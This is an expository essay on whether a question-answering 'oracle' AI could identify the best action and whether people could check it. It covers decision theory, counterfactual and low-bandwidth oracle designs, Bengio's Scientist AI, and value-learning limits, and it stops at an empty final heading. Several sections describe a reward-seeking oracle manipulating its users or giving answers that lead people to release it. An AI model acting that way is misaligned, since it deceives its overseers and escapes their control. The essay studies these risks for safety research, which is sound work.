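# Can an oracle AI tell us the best thing to do, and could we check its answer?

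## What an oracle is, and what "optimal" can mean

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence system that only answers questions, so it affects the world only when people act on its answers. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from causing harm, have discussed this design as a cautious way to use a machine more capable than its users, because people could draw on its knowledge and still make every decision themselves. Advice on what to do is the hardest use to assess. Could an oracle usefully identify the best action, given what people value, and could people, who have limited time and reasoning power, check its answer?

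An oracle is usually contrasted with an agent, a system that acts in the world directly. If a user requests a trip to Lisbon, the oracle names a flight, while the agent buys the ticket. The oracle may know as much and plan as well as the agent, but it can affect the world only through its answers. A chatbot that only returns text comes close to this definition, but the same underlying model stops fitting it once an operator lets it send e-mail or run programs. An oracle's answers can still cause harm. One could persuade a ministry to build a dam, for example, and limiting a system to text does not guarantee that its answers are honest or correct.

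In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary black box that solves any instance of a given problem in a single step, even if no computer program could solve that problem. Its answers are correct by definition. An oracle AI is a program running on real hardware, so it takes time and can be wrong, and its users need some reason to believe its answers.

### Four kinds of question

The council of a town on a river that floods might ask an oracle for a prediction, such as whether the river will rise above four metres this winter. It might ask how to achieve a goal it has already chosen, such as keeping water out of the high street for less than two million pounds. It might ask the oracle to compare two options, such as building a flood wall and moving the forty lowest houses. Or it might ask, "What is the best thing to do?"

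*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), by the economist Herbert Simon, sets out the parts of a formal model of choice, which make it easier to see how these questions differ. The model has a set of possible actions, A, and within it a usually smaller set that the chooser considers. It also has a set of possible outcomes, S, and a pay-off function, V, which gives each outcome s a value V(s). Finally, it includes information about which outcomes may follow each action, with probabilities if possible.

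The council's prediction concerns only outcomes and their probabilities. Nobody has to say how bad a flood would be, and by spring everyone will know how high the river rose. When the council asks for means to an end, it has already made a crude value judgement by marking some outcomes as acceptable (dry street, budget kept), and the oracle only has to search A for an action that leads to one of them. To choose between the wall and the houses, somebody also has to weigh money and safety against the wish of forty households to stay where they are. To find the best thing to do, the oracle needs that weighing for every outcome that matters and the whole of A, including actions nobody on the council has thought of.

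The comparison and the request for the best action are normative questions, about what is good or ought to be done rather than what is or will be the case. The distinction is not perfectly sharp. A plan that keeps the high street dry by flooding the next village meets the council's stated goal, but the council would still reject it because its real goal included more than it wrote down.

### Best in fact and best in expectation

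An action is optimal if no available alternative is better by a stated measure of value, given stated information. People are more likely to forget to specify the information than the measure of value, but changing the information can completely change which action is optimal.

On one reading, the optimal action is the one that in fact turns out best, regardless of what anyone knows. Objective consequentialism is a moral theory built on this reading. *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* (Hájek 2024) gives its standard statement, that a morally right action is one that has the best consequences.

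The other reading ranks actions by expected utility, where "utility" is just a number for how good an outcome is. Suppose an action a could lead to outcomes O₁, O₂ and so on. Multiply the value of each outcome by its probability given the action, and add up the products:

$$EU(a) = \sum_i V(O_i)\,\Pr(O_i \mid a)$$

The term "expected utility" is a little misleading because it is not the amount of utility that anyone expects, as Feldman (2006) points out in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*. A lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 0 or 100 has an expected value of 50, but it never pays 50. The probabilities are based on the chooser's evidence, so a person can choose optimally in this sense and still be unlucky.

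It is tempting to think of the action that is best in expectation as the chooser's best guess at the action that is best in fact. The philosopher Frank Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, gave a case that shows why this is a mistake. Jill, a doctor, has three drugs that she could give her patient John. Drug A will certainly help him, though it falls short of a perfect result. Of drugs B and C, one would cure him completely and the other would kill him, and Jill cannot tell which is which. With some illustrative numbers, and an even chance for each possibility, the case looks like this:

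| Drug | Value if B is the cure | Value if C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 100 | −1,000 | −450 |
| C | −1,000 | 100 | −450 |

The figure for B is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −450, and the figure for C is the same. Jill should give A, even though she is certain that it is not in fact the best drug, since in either column some other drug scores 100. If she ranked the drugs by their chance of being the best, A would come last.

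The safe drug still has the highest expected value when death is given a less extreme value. In Feldman's version of the case, each gamble yields plus or minus 100, the safe drug yields 75 and no treatment yields minus 50. Each gamble then has an expected value of 0, compared with 75 for the safe drug. Donald Regan in 1980 and Derek Parfit in 2011 gave cases with the same structure, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. The main entry, *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, uses Jill's case to distinguish objective, subjective and prospective "oughts". Roughly, these depend on the facts, on what the agent believes, and on what the agent's evidence supports.

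Suppose that Jill asks an oracle which drug is best. If the oracle has only her evidence, the right answer is A, which she could have worked out herself. If the oracle also has a test result showing that B is the cure, the right answer is B. Hearing this answer changes Jill's evidence too, and if she has good enough reason to believe it, B is now the best drug in expectation for her as well. The oracle's extra evidence is worth 20 points in this case, because John gets an outcome worth 100 instead of 80.

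Most real oracles would have more evidence than the asker, but not all of it. Such a system could at most identify the action that is best in expectation given its own evidence. That may be neither the action Jill would have picked alone nor the one that will turn out best. So the answer "B is best" is incomplete until the asker knows whose information it is based on.

### The best program for a limited machine

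Feldman argues that anyone who gave up on actual utility because it was impractical has no reason to turn to expected utility. He thinks expected utility seems practical in Jill's case, where she can work out the expected values but not which drug is the cure, because the example is so simple. A real doctor has far more than four options. Feldman found a website listing at least 24,000 drugs available for prescription in the United States, before counting doses and combinations. If an outcome is a whole way that the world might go afterwards, each prescription has at least thousands of possible outcomes, and the doctor would need a value and a probability for every one. To find the option that is actually best, she would need to know only what each option would lead to. Feldman's argument is strong against calculating the exact maximum, but weaker against making rough estimates for a few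 serious candidates. Jill would make such estimates in practice, but she could then no longer claim that her choice is optimal.

One response is to stop looking for the best option. Simon wanted an account of rational choice that fits the information and computing power that people and other organisms have. His main simplification was to give outcomes only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. The chooser sets the standard for a satisfactory outcome, which psychologists call an aspiration level, then examines the alternatives one at a time and takes the first that meets it. Simon later called this satisficing.

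Simon's example is a house sale. The seller decides that $15,000 is acceptable and takes the first offer that reaches it. Offers often arrive one after another, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. This is one of Simon's replies to the objection that a rational seller should care about the difference between $16,000 and $25,000. He also tried this kind of search on two middle-game chess positions. There are about 10²⁴ legal variations over sixteen moves, eight by each player. By looking for a clearly won position instead of the best move, he needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play.

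Simon suggests that the standard rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. A seller could also calculate her standard, which is the lowest price she will accept. In an appendix, Simon proves that the best acceptance price on any day equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing that day's offer and then continuing optimally. Suppose she gets one offer a day, equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and must take whatever comes on the last day. She can expect $15,000 on the last day, so on the day before she should refuse anything lower. Half the time she will sell that day, for an average of $17,500, and otherwise she can expect $15,000 on the last day. Her expected price over the two days is therefore $16,250, which is her acceptance price on the day before them. But this calculation requires nearly complete information about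 future offers. A seller without it starts with a high acceptance price and adjusts it as offers come in.

Once an option meets the standard, there is no need to find out whether a better one exists. This matters for anyone who takes advice, because it is easier to check that an option meets a standard than that it is the best. A seller can check that an offer is above $15,000, but not that waiting another week would have brought nothing better.

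Simon's work founded the study of bounded rationality. The term now covers a wide range of descriptive, normative and prescriptive accounts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian objected that satisficing describes how various agents behave but gives no general theory of how a limited agent should be built. They kept the idea of an optimum but applied it to an agent's program instead of its actions.

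They reach this position by ruling out other ideals. A perfectly rational agent maximises expected utility at every instant, given its own beliefs. It need not know everything, but it would have to choose without taking any time to think, which no real agent can do outside trivial settings. A second ideal is a program that eventually finds the choice that was right when it started thinking, but in chess such a program might take 10⁵⁰ times too long to find the right move. A third is a program that chooses the best sequence of computations to perform before each move, but choosing the computations also takes time and is often harder than choosing the move.

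What a designer does control is the program. Let M be a machine, L_M the set of programs that can run on it, and **E** a set of environments that it might face, each with a probability. Write V(l, M, **E**) for the expected value of what happens when program l runs on M in those environments, with all its delays included. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l \in L_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

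that is, a program with a value at least as high as that of any other program that fits the machine. Perfect rationality takes the same maximum over every conceivable way of responding to the world, whether or not any program could produce it in time. For a chess computer with eight megabytes of memory and a tournament clock, a perfectly rational player is impossible. A bounded-optimal one must exist, because only finitely many programs fit in eight megabytes and at least one of them does best.

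An example from Russell and Subramanian shows how a time limit can change which program is best. A machine has three decision rules, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and yield decisions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 respectively. If the deadline is known to be 6 seconds, the best program runs the 5-second rule, even though the 7-second rule makes better decisions. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds, the 7-second rule finishes in time 30 per cent of the time, so its expected value is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The 5-second rule finishes in time half the time, so its expected value is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and it is still the better choice.

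This definition gives no assurance about any single answer. The best chess program for a small computer will still play some moves that a longer search would have rejected. Similarly, an oracle could make the best possible use of its hardware and still recommend an action that is not the best in fact, or even the best in expectation given its evidence. It is also unclear whether anyone could know that an oracle was bounded-optimal. The computer scientist Sanmay Das, who thinks bounded optimality is the right goal for design, warns that the designer must assume a set of problems that the agent will face, with no obvious criterion for choosing it. Even given such a set, finding a provably bounded-optimal program will typically be intractable.

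### What has to hold for an answer to help

For an oracle's answer to help, the question must have an answer, the oracle must be able to find it, and the asker must have reason to accept it. "Which drug is best?" has no definite answer until someone specifies how to measure value and what information to use. Even then, the oracle may lack the test results or computing time to find the answer. And if it correctly names drug B, Jill may have no more reason to trust it than a coin flip. In that case, B is still worth minus 450 to her, and she should still give A.

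## The view that question-answering systems can give useful advice

People can test a lot of useful advice before they rely on it. If an oracle designs a better bulldozer, engineers can build one, try it out and scrap it if it breaks down. But people couldn't try out a new world economy before adopting it, and they might not be able to return to the old one. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew this contrast in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), an early paper on how to use an oracle. They preferred questions with answers that people can check, reverse and understand. A mathematical proof in a formal language is especially easy to check because a simple program can go through it line by line.

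Even an everyday question demands a lot of an oracle. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom called accuracy an "AI-complete" problem, meaning one as hard as building a machine with general human-level intelligence. The town council wanted more for the high street than it wrote down, and an oracle would have to work out the rest. To answer open questions well, it would need to know a great deal about people, which would make its advice more valuable but also make it better at manipulating them.

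In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed what he called tool AI, which shows users its options and reasons and leaves the choice to them. Asked about the river, such a tool might list the wall, the house moves and a new drainage channel, with the cost of each and the assumptions behind its flood estimates. A councillor who knows that the channel would cross a gas main can reject it even if they can't design anything better. But councillors can only check reasons they can follow, and they still depend on the tool to choose a few good options from thousands.

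*In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, by the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes, responds to the common objection that companies will build agents anyway, because a system that acts for itself gets more done than one that waits for people. Byrnes argues that an oracle need not stay weak, since people can ask it how to build a more capable successor, make the changes themselves and then question the successor. They can also ask it how to design a safe agent. He adds that society will have to forbid some powerful and dangerous system sooner or later, however good its safe systems are by then. He thinks auditors would find it easier to enforce a rule that advanced AI may only put pixels on a screen than a rule limiting an agent's impact.

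Byrnes assumes that researchers have already built an honest oracle. If they have not, asking the system to design a successor is a bad idea. The request is more like the economy example than the bulldozer one, since a flaw might only show up once the more capable system is running. One commenter on the post added that keeping people in the loop takes time, which matters in fields such as high-frequency trading. By 2025 the leading AI companies were concentrating on general-purpose agents, as Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) noted in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. In 2022 Byrnes added a disclaimer that the post was old, had some errors and did not reflect his current thinking.

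### Answers that change what they predict

Even an honest oracle can give a harmful answer if the answer affects the thing it describes. Suppose the town's bank is shaky and its depositors read the oracle's forecasts. If the oracle puts the chance of failure at 50 per cent or more, they withdraw their money, and the chance becomes 90 per cent. If it gives a lower figure, they leave their money in, and the chance is 10 per cent. Forecasts of 90 per cent and 10 per cent would therefore both be accurate. The town would much prefer the second, but accuracy alone gives no basis for choosing it.

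Sometimes no accurate forecast exists. Suppose the council puts up flood barriers whenever the oracle forecasts at least a 50 per cent chance of a flood, and the barriers cut the risk from 70 per cent to 10 per cent. If the oracle forecasts 50 per cent or more, the council puts up the barriers and the risk falls to 10 per cent, so the forecast is too high. If it forecasts less than 50 per cent, the council doesn't put them up and the risk stays at 70 per cent, so the forecast is too low.

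In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) built a small example of a forecast that partly confirms itself. They trained a neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, which would earn 25, 24 and so on down to 0 if nobody saw the prediction. When the prediction was public, a company earned 70 per cent of that amount plus 60 per cent of the network's prediction. If a company would have earned 6 and the network predicted 6, it earned 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

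The network learned only from cases in which nobody saw its prediction. Its error in those cases fell to zero, but its public predictions stayed wrong. For the company in the example, a public forecast of 10.5 would have come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. But 10.5 is not obviously the better answer, because an investor who wants to know how strong the business is without the publicity should prefer 6.

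Armstrong and O'Rourke trained the network in this odd way because they make pessimistic assumptions: an oracle seeks reward, it may be arbitrarily intelligent, and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it. If release brings the highest reward, the oracle will give that answer. They offer two designs that should be safe even under these assumptions.

### Two designs for an oracle that seeks reward

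In the first design, the counterfactual oracle, the oracle can earn a reward only if nobody reads its answer. Say the council wants to know some quantity F, such as the highest level of the river this winter. The oracle produces an answer, o. Usually it then gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only afterwards does the council read the answer. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" happens instead. Nobody ever sees the answer, and an automatic system stores it, waits until spring, records the true level and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The reward is

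$$R = I_E\,S(F, o)$$

where I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule. This is a formula that gives the highest expected score to a forecaster who reports the true expected value. One such rule is −(F − o)². Suppose F is 1 if the river rises above four metres and 0 if it does not, and the oracle thinks the chance is 30 per cent. If it answers 0.3, its expected score is −0.21. It would expect −0.25 from an answer of 0.5, and −0.30 from an answer of 0.

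The oracle gets no reward whenever the council reads its answer, so it has no reason to manipulate the council. Its best policy is to answer as if nobody will read the answer. The council can allow answers of any length, and can ask many questions at once by adding up the scores for the answers.

The design depends on what people do after an erasure. The automatic system must be able to measure F, and nobody must be able to tamper with it. If a hospital asks whether a treatment will work, it must still test the treatment after an erasure, or the oracle has no reason to answer well. The hospital also can't ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle might foresee this, and its forecast would then account for how people will react to the second oracle's answer.

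"What is best?" is a poor question for this design, because no instrument can measure how good an action is. The council could use a rough measure instead, such as flood damage in pounds over ten years, and ask for a forecast for each option. But an option's forecast can be scored only if the council carries out that option after an erasure, without having seen the forecast, so the council would have to be willing to build the wall or move the houses blind. In Jackson's example, Jill would have to be willing to give John a drug that might kill him. Doctors accept something similar in a randomised trial when they are unsure which treatment is better, but a government could hardly accept it for a new world economy.

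In the low-bandwidth oracle, people always read the answer, but the oracle has to choose it from a fixed list that they believe is safe. In the most extreme version, it can only answer yes or no. Armstrong and O'Rourke also give the example of a list of companies on a stock exchange, where the task is to name the one whose shares will do best over the next week. If there are |L| companies and the oracle's choice comes r-th, it gets

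$$R = \frac{|L| - r}{|L| - 1}$$

which is 1 for the best company and 0 for the worst. The oracle must care only about the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are each harmless but dangerous in combination. Two oracles could combine their answers in the same way. Suppose that people trust messages of up to 5 bits, which allow 32 different answers, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could get 5 bits from each of two oracles, but only if they can check and reward the first half of the answer before they run the second oracle.

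Because people read the answers, this oracle can make its own predictions come true. If it names an unremarkable share, investors may rush to buy it and make it the top performer. The design is best suited to questions where announcing an answer does not change which answer is best.

An oracle can handle some questions that are close to advice. To find the most promising research project on a list, a funder can fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. The funder's verdict can be entirely subjective. A council could try this with small grants, but it cannot build two rival flood schemes on the same stretch of river. People also have to write the list, so the oracle cannot suggest an action that none of them has thought of. And the oracle optimizes for whatever will look best when the judges give their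 verdict. If they judge a flood wall after ten years, it can get the top score even if it starts to crack in the twelfth.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Both designs start with an oracle that has goals and try to remove its incentive or ability to manipulate people. In a 2025 paper, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues instead propose training a system that has no goals, which they call Scientist AI. They note that it resembles earlier oracle designs. They argue that an AI system can be a dangerous agent only if it has intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goals. Scientist AI is meant to have the intelligence but no goals, and it can only output probabilities. They hope that scientists will use it in research, including research on building more capable AI safely, and that it can also check the actions that AI agents propose.

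The system has a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. For a question X, a possible answer Y and data D, the ideal output is

$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(Y \mid X, T)\,P(T \mid D)$$

This is an average of the predictions of every theory T, weighted by the theory's Bayesian posterior, which is its probability given the data. A theory gets more weight if it makes the data likely, and exponentially less weight the longer its description is.

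Suppose two theories about the riverbed fit the council's records equally well. A new wall has a 2 per cent chance of collapsing according to the shorter theory, and a 40 per cent chance according to the other, which is one bit longer. If each extra bit halves a theory's weight, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, and the right output is the weighted average, about 15 per cent. A neural network trained in the ordinary way might settle on the shorter theory and report 2 per cent. No computer can compute the average over every possible theory, so a neural network would have to approximate it. As of 2025, researchers had tried the relevant methods only on short theories in particular fields.

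*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea into a formal safety argument. A language model learns to continue text as a person would, so it can pick up people's errors, lies and goals along with their knowledge. To avoid this, the paper proposes labelling most training text as a record that somebody said something. For example, "the wall is safe" becomes "the builder stated in 2025 that the wall is safe". The predictor then has to estimate whether the wall really is safe, because that is one possible explanation of why the builder said so. Users could therefore ask whether the wall is safe, instead of what a builder would say about it.

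The other part is that training may not reward or penalise the predictor for what happens when people use its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results, and even choosing between two versions of the predictor by comparing their errors after release. If people later observe what a forecast led to, they can add it to the data for a new training run, as another fact to explain. The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, but it has no incentive to prefer one effect to another. The paper calls such a predictor honest, meaning that it is calibrated and does not choose its answers strategically, though it can still be wrong.

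Separate, ordinary code, which people can audit, decides which answers to release. For each answer, the predictor estimates the probability p of a specified harm in two cases, one where the code releases the answer and one where it withholds it. The code withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by more than a set amount. For example, a rise in probability from 1 to 2 per cent increases the log-odds by about 0.70.

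When a forecast can affect the outcome, the same code looks for one that the predictor would still make after accounting for its publication. In the bank example, both 10 per cent and 90 per cent pass this test, and the code can pick 10 per cent because it leads to less harm. If no forecast passes, the code can publish the one with the smallest error. In the flood-barrier example, that forecast is just under 50 per cent, which keeps the barriers in the shed and leaves the street with a 70 per cent risk of flooding. A forecast of exactly 50 per cent would have a larger error but would protect the street. So even a system that only makes predictions may need people to decide which outcomes they want.

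### What the safety argument establishes

Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues consider harms that require many coordinated errors. In one of their examples, a chatbot gradually damages its users' mental health while a predictor that is supposed to screen its messages keeps approving them. They define a predictor as dangerous if using it, even with the safety check in place, would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a limit set by the designers. At every step of training, they prove,

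$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

Each predictor that training could start from can be grouped with others that have about the same training loss, which measures how far a predictor is from the correct posterior. R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the fraction of dangerous predictors in a group. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

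The proof takes a few lines once C is assumed to be finite. The hard part is to show that C and R are small, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can calculate either directly. It argues that C is probably small because training contains no signal that points towards dangerous predictors. For R, it gives the example of a chatbot that sends 100 critical messages to each of 100 users, so that the predictor has to make 10,000 wrong approvals. If 1 per cent of predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

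They stress that this number is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. But the case for a tiny R is much weaker without independence. A network that had wrongly learned that flattery is harmless might approve all 10,000 messages for that one reason. They also acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be far more common if the harmful errors barely affect the training loss, and they suggest searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

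The argument also assumes that the data and the initial weights on theories are not slanted towards a harmful result. It further assumes that the ideal posterior, with its safety check, is itself safe enough over the whole period of use, and many releases that are each acceptable could add up to a large risk. The paper describes what the labelling of the training data must achieve but gives no finished method for doing it, and it reports no trained system.

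The argument does not cover honest mistakes. If the data contain no sign of a weak layer under the riverbed, an honest predictor could give the wall a 2 per cent chance of collapse, and the wall could still fall the next spring. The theorem measures safety by what the posterior predicts, which may differ from what is true. It also excludes deliberate misuse, questions designed to trick the system, agents built on top of the predictor and groups of predictors that interact. The exclusion of honest mistakes matters most to someone seeking advice, because the argument gives some reason to think that the predictor is not trying to steer its users, but much less reason to think that any particular answer is right.

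### Asking a predictor what is best

The predictor can assign a probability only to a statement that is true or false. Bengio and colleagues count "Red is the best color" as an invalid statement, because it expresses a preference, but "Yoshua prefers the color red over others" as a valid one. "The wall is the best option" is harder to classify, since philosophers disagree about whether moral claims can be true or false. Bengio and colleagues try to stay neutral by recording who said what, because "Agent A said 'torture is wrong'" is true or false on any view of ethics. They do not guarantee that the predictor would find moral truths, if any exist.

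This is a reasonable way to handle the training data, but it does not help a council that wants to know whether the wall is best. The system's builders must decide whether "the wall is best" is a valid statement. If it is not, the predictor has nothing to estimate. If it is, the council might get an answer of 80 per cent, but no later measurement of the river or the wall would show whether the claim was true.

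The council could ask a factual question instead, such as whether most residents will approve of the wall in ten years. The predictor can answer that, and in ten years the council can check the answer against residents' opinions. But residents can approve of a bad decision, perhaps because they never learn how much better the alternative would have been.

A better approach is for people to supply the values and the predictor to supply the probabilities. These are the two ingredients of the expected-utility formula. Take Jill's drugs again, with 80 for the safe drug A, 100 for a cure and −1,000 for death. If p is the probability that B is the cure, B is better than A when

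$$100p - 1{,}000(1 - p) > 80$$

which means that p must be above about 98.2 per cent. Jill can ask the predictor for p, a purely factual question, and work out the rest herself. If she thought that death was ten times worse, at −10,000, she would need p to be above 99.8 per cent. A forecast of 99 per cent would therefore lead her to give B with the first set of values and A with the second. The predictor never has to say which drug is best, and Jill can see exactly where her own values enter the decision.

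This is the strongest version of the case for asking an oracle, and it works well when there are only three drugs and three possible outcomes. For the council, someone also has to come up with the options, because the predictor only evaluates statements it is given. A program could generate thousands of plans and rank them by the predictor's forecasts. If it also carried out the top-ranked plan and repeated the process, the whole system would be an agent. Bengio and colleagues had already pointed out this risk in 2025.

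Even if the program only reports its ranking, it needs a definition of a good outcome that covers every plan it might consider. The 2026 argument avoids most of this problem because it needs only a definition of harm, which people choose and the safety check uses to block answers. According to that argument, the definition does not have to be perfect, but one that could withstand optimisation pressure, meaning a powerful search for anything that scores well on it, would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. A search for the best plan puts that kind of pressure on a definition. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to oracles on similar grounds in 2008, arguing that a machine cannot say what people should do unless it already has their values.

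## The view that asking for the best action presupposes a solution to the value problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argued that a very powerful AI would be safe only if it shared human values. He called such a system Friendly AI, and nobody knew how to build one. His *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) rejects the idea that an oracle avoids this problem because a system that only answers questions needs no values of its own. It argues that building an oracle only moves the problem elsewhere.

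Suppose someone types "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?" and the oracle gives the correct answer. To pick out that program, the oracle must be able to tell which programs would do the right thing in every situation they might meet. That requires a full account of what "right" means, which the builders lacked. Yudkowsky called the question "FAI-complete", by analogy with "AI-complete", because any system that can answer it must already have solved every hard part of Friendly AI. The plan looks easier only because it leaves the hard part to a later step, when people ask the finished oracle what is right.

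Yudkowsky added that an oracle that knew what people should ask would not need them to ask it, so its builders might as well let it act. This part of the argument is weaker, because a council could have good reasons to make the decision itself, such as the chance that the oracle is wrong or the residents' right to a vote. He did not claim that oracles are impossible, and in the comments he wondered how much safety one would add. But he thought that building a Friendly oracle would still require all of the theory.

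### How much of "right" a question needs

Yudkowsky's argument works for the question about code, because that program has to handle every situation, but not for every normative question. If Jill asks whether to give John a painkiller or cyanide for his headache, almost any account of human values gives the same answer, so the oracle needs to know very little about Jill's values.

Let 𝒱 be the set of all the value functions that might be the right one. An oracle can safely say that action a is better than action b if

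$$EU_V(a) > EU_V(b) \quad \text{for every } V \in \mathcal{V}$$

In the earlier example of Jill's drugs, let the safe drug A be worth 80, a cure 100 and death an unknown value d. If B is equally likely to cure or kill her, it is worth 50 + d/2, which is less than 80 whenever d is below 60. The oracle can therefore recommend A without knowing exactly how bad death is. If B has a 99 per cent chance of being the cure, the choice does depend on how bad death is, but the oracle only has to ask Jill whether d is above −1,900.

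This works less well for "What is the best thing to do?", because many possible plans will affect things nobody thought to put a value on. Even a question about means can have this problem. An oracle could warn the council that a plan would flood the next village only if it knew the council would mind.

Yudkowsky's argument also leaves open how the oracle gets its knowledge of values. If it could learn them from people, its builders would not have to write them all down. Much alignment research takes this approach and treats a person's values as preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a view on which a system is aligned with someone if it acts to satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible. An obvious way to learn preferences is to watch what people do.

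### Why behaviour does not reveal values

Inferring what someone wants from what they do is called inverse reinforcement learning. The method usually assumes that people choose the best option, perhaps with random errors. But people also make systematic mistakes, so the machine has to infer their goals and their mistakes together. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), proved that behaviour alone cannot separate the two.

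Suppose a councillor, Ann, votes for the flood wall when the river is high and for road repairs when it is low. An oracle has watched her long enough to predict every vote. The table gives three accounts of what she gets from each option.

| River | Option | Reward R | Reward −R | No preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Wall (her vote) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| High | Roads | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | Wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
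| Low | Roads (her vote) | 1 | −1 | 0 |

If Ann is rational and has reward R, she picks the option that scores higher on R, which gives these votes. If she is anti-rational and has reward −R, she picks the option that scores lower on −R, which gives the same votes. If she has no preferences, she may follow the rule "wall when high, roads when low", which also gives the same votes.

We can't tell these accounts apart by watching Ann, however long we watch, but they lead to different advice. When the river is high, an oracle that attributes R to Ann should tell her to vote for the wall. If it attributes −R to her, it should tell her to vote for the roads, because they score 0 and the wall scores −1. If it attributes no preferences to her, it has no advice to give.

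Mindermann and Armstrong describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner includes all of the person's biases and turns the reward function into a policy π, which is what the person does in each situation. A pair fits the person if p(R) = π. For any reward function and any policy, some planner makes the pair fit, because p can be the planner that produces π whatever the reward is.

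A wrong guess can lead to a policy much worse than the best possible one. The difference in value between the two policies is called regret. An earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues implies that, whatever an AI system does, its regret is at least half of the largest possible regret under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

Asking Ann what she wants doesn't solve the problem on its own, because what she says is also behaviour. An anti-rational Ann who wanted the roads would say she wanted the wall. The oracle can learn from her answer only if it assumes that people usually say what they want. Mindermann and Armstrong see the result as a case of David Hume's point that we can't conclude what ought to be from what is without some further assumption.

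### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. The predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose similarly gives less weight to longer theories. It seems reasonable to hope that a rational Ann is a simpler explanation than an anti-rational one.

Mindermann and Armstrong measure the complexity K of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, which is called its Kolmogorov complexity. Start with a program that outputs any pair (p, R) that fits Ann. A programmer can add a line that applies p to R, and the program will then output her policy. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the three accounts in the table. For example, "score 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else" gives the perfectly rational Ann. If c is the length of the extra lines,

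$$K(\text{account in the table}) \le K(p, R) + c$$

This is true for every pair that fits, including the simplest one, so all three accounts are almost as simple as any explanation can be. Whatever the sensible explanation of Ann is, its opposite, (−p, −R), fits equally well and is only two minus signs longer.

The sensible explanation is probably much longer than the accounts in the table, because it has to specify which of her choices were mistakes and how large they were. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation of what those buyers really wanted would have to include these effects. If each extra bit halves an explanation's weight, one that is 100 bits longer than its rival gets about 10⁻³⁰ of the rival's weight.

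Mindermann and Armstrong offer the claim about length as a conjecture. They support it with evidence that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between people and even within one person, and with the long failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple rule. The inequality depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol, but only if they already knew the explanation. The editor who republished Armstrong's blog post on the result cautioned that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity, though he thought other ways of favouring simplicity would probably fail too.

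Yet people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people share some "normative assumptions" that they did not get from observation. Some are easy to state, such as the assumption that people are not always anti-rational. If a man picks up a knife and makes a sandwich, nobody concludes that he was trying to stab himself and failed. The assumption rules out that explanation, but it leaves countless others.

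A commenter on the original post, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, suggested inferring people's values by assuming that they learn. A toddler offered a cupcake and a cricket might eat the cricket the first time and cry. If by the fiftieth time he reliably eats the cupcake and smiles, he probably prefers cupcakes. That seems right for cupcakes, but a new smoker also reaches for cigarettes more and more reliably, and many smokers wish they didn't.

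The alignment researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion without the theorem. He imagined a machine with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations. He thought that how such a machine could work out even roughly what the person wants was still a wide open problem. The machine could use the table to vote exactly as Ann does, but it would copy her mistakes. To do better, it needs a model of those mistakes, which he thought would probably be as hard to write as a complete model of her behaviour. A simple model of error works for narrow tasks such as driving, but Christiano doubted that it would work for designing a city or setting policy, where a council would most want advice.

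### Three ways to word the question

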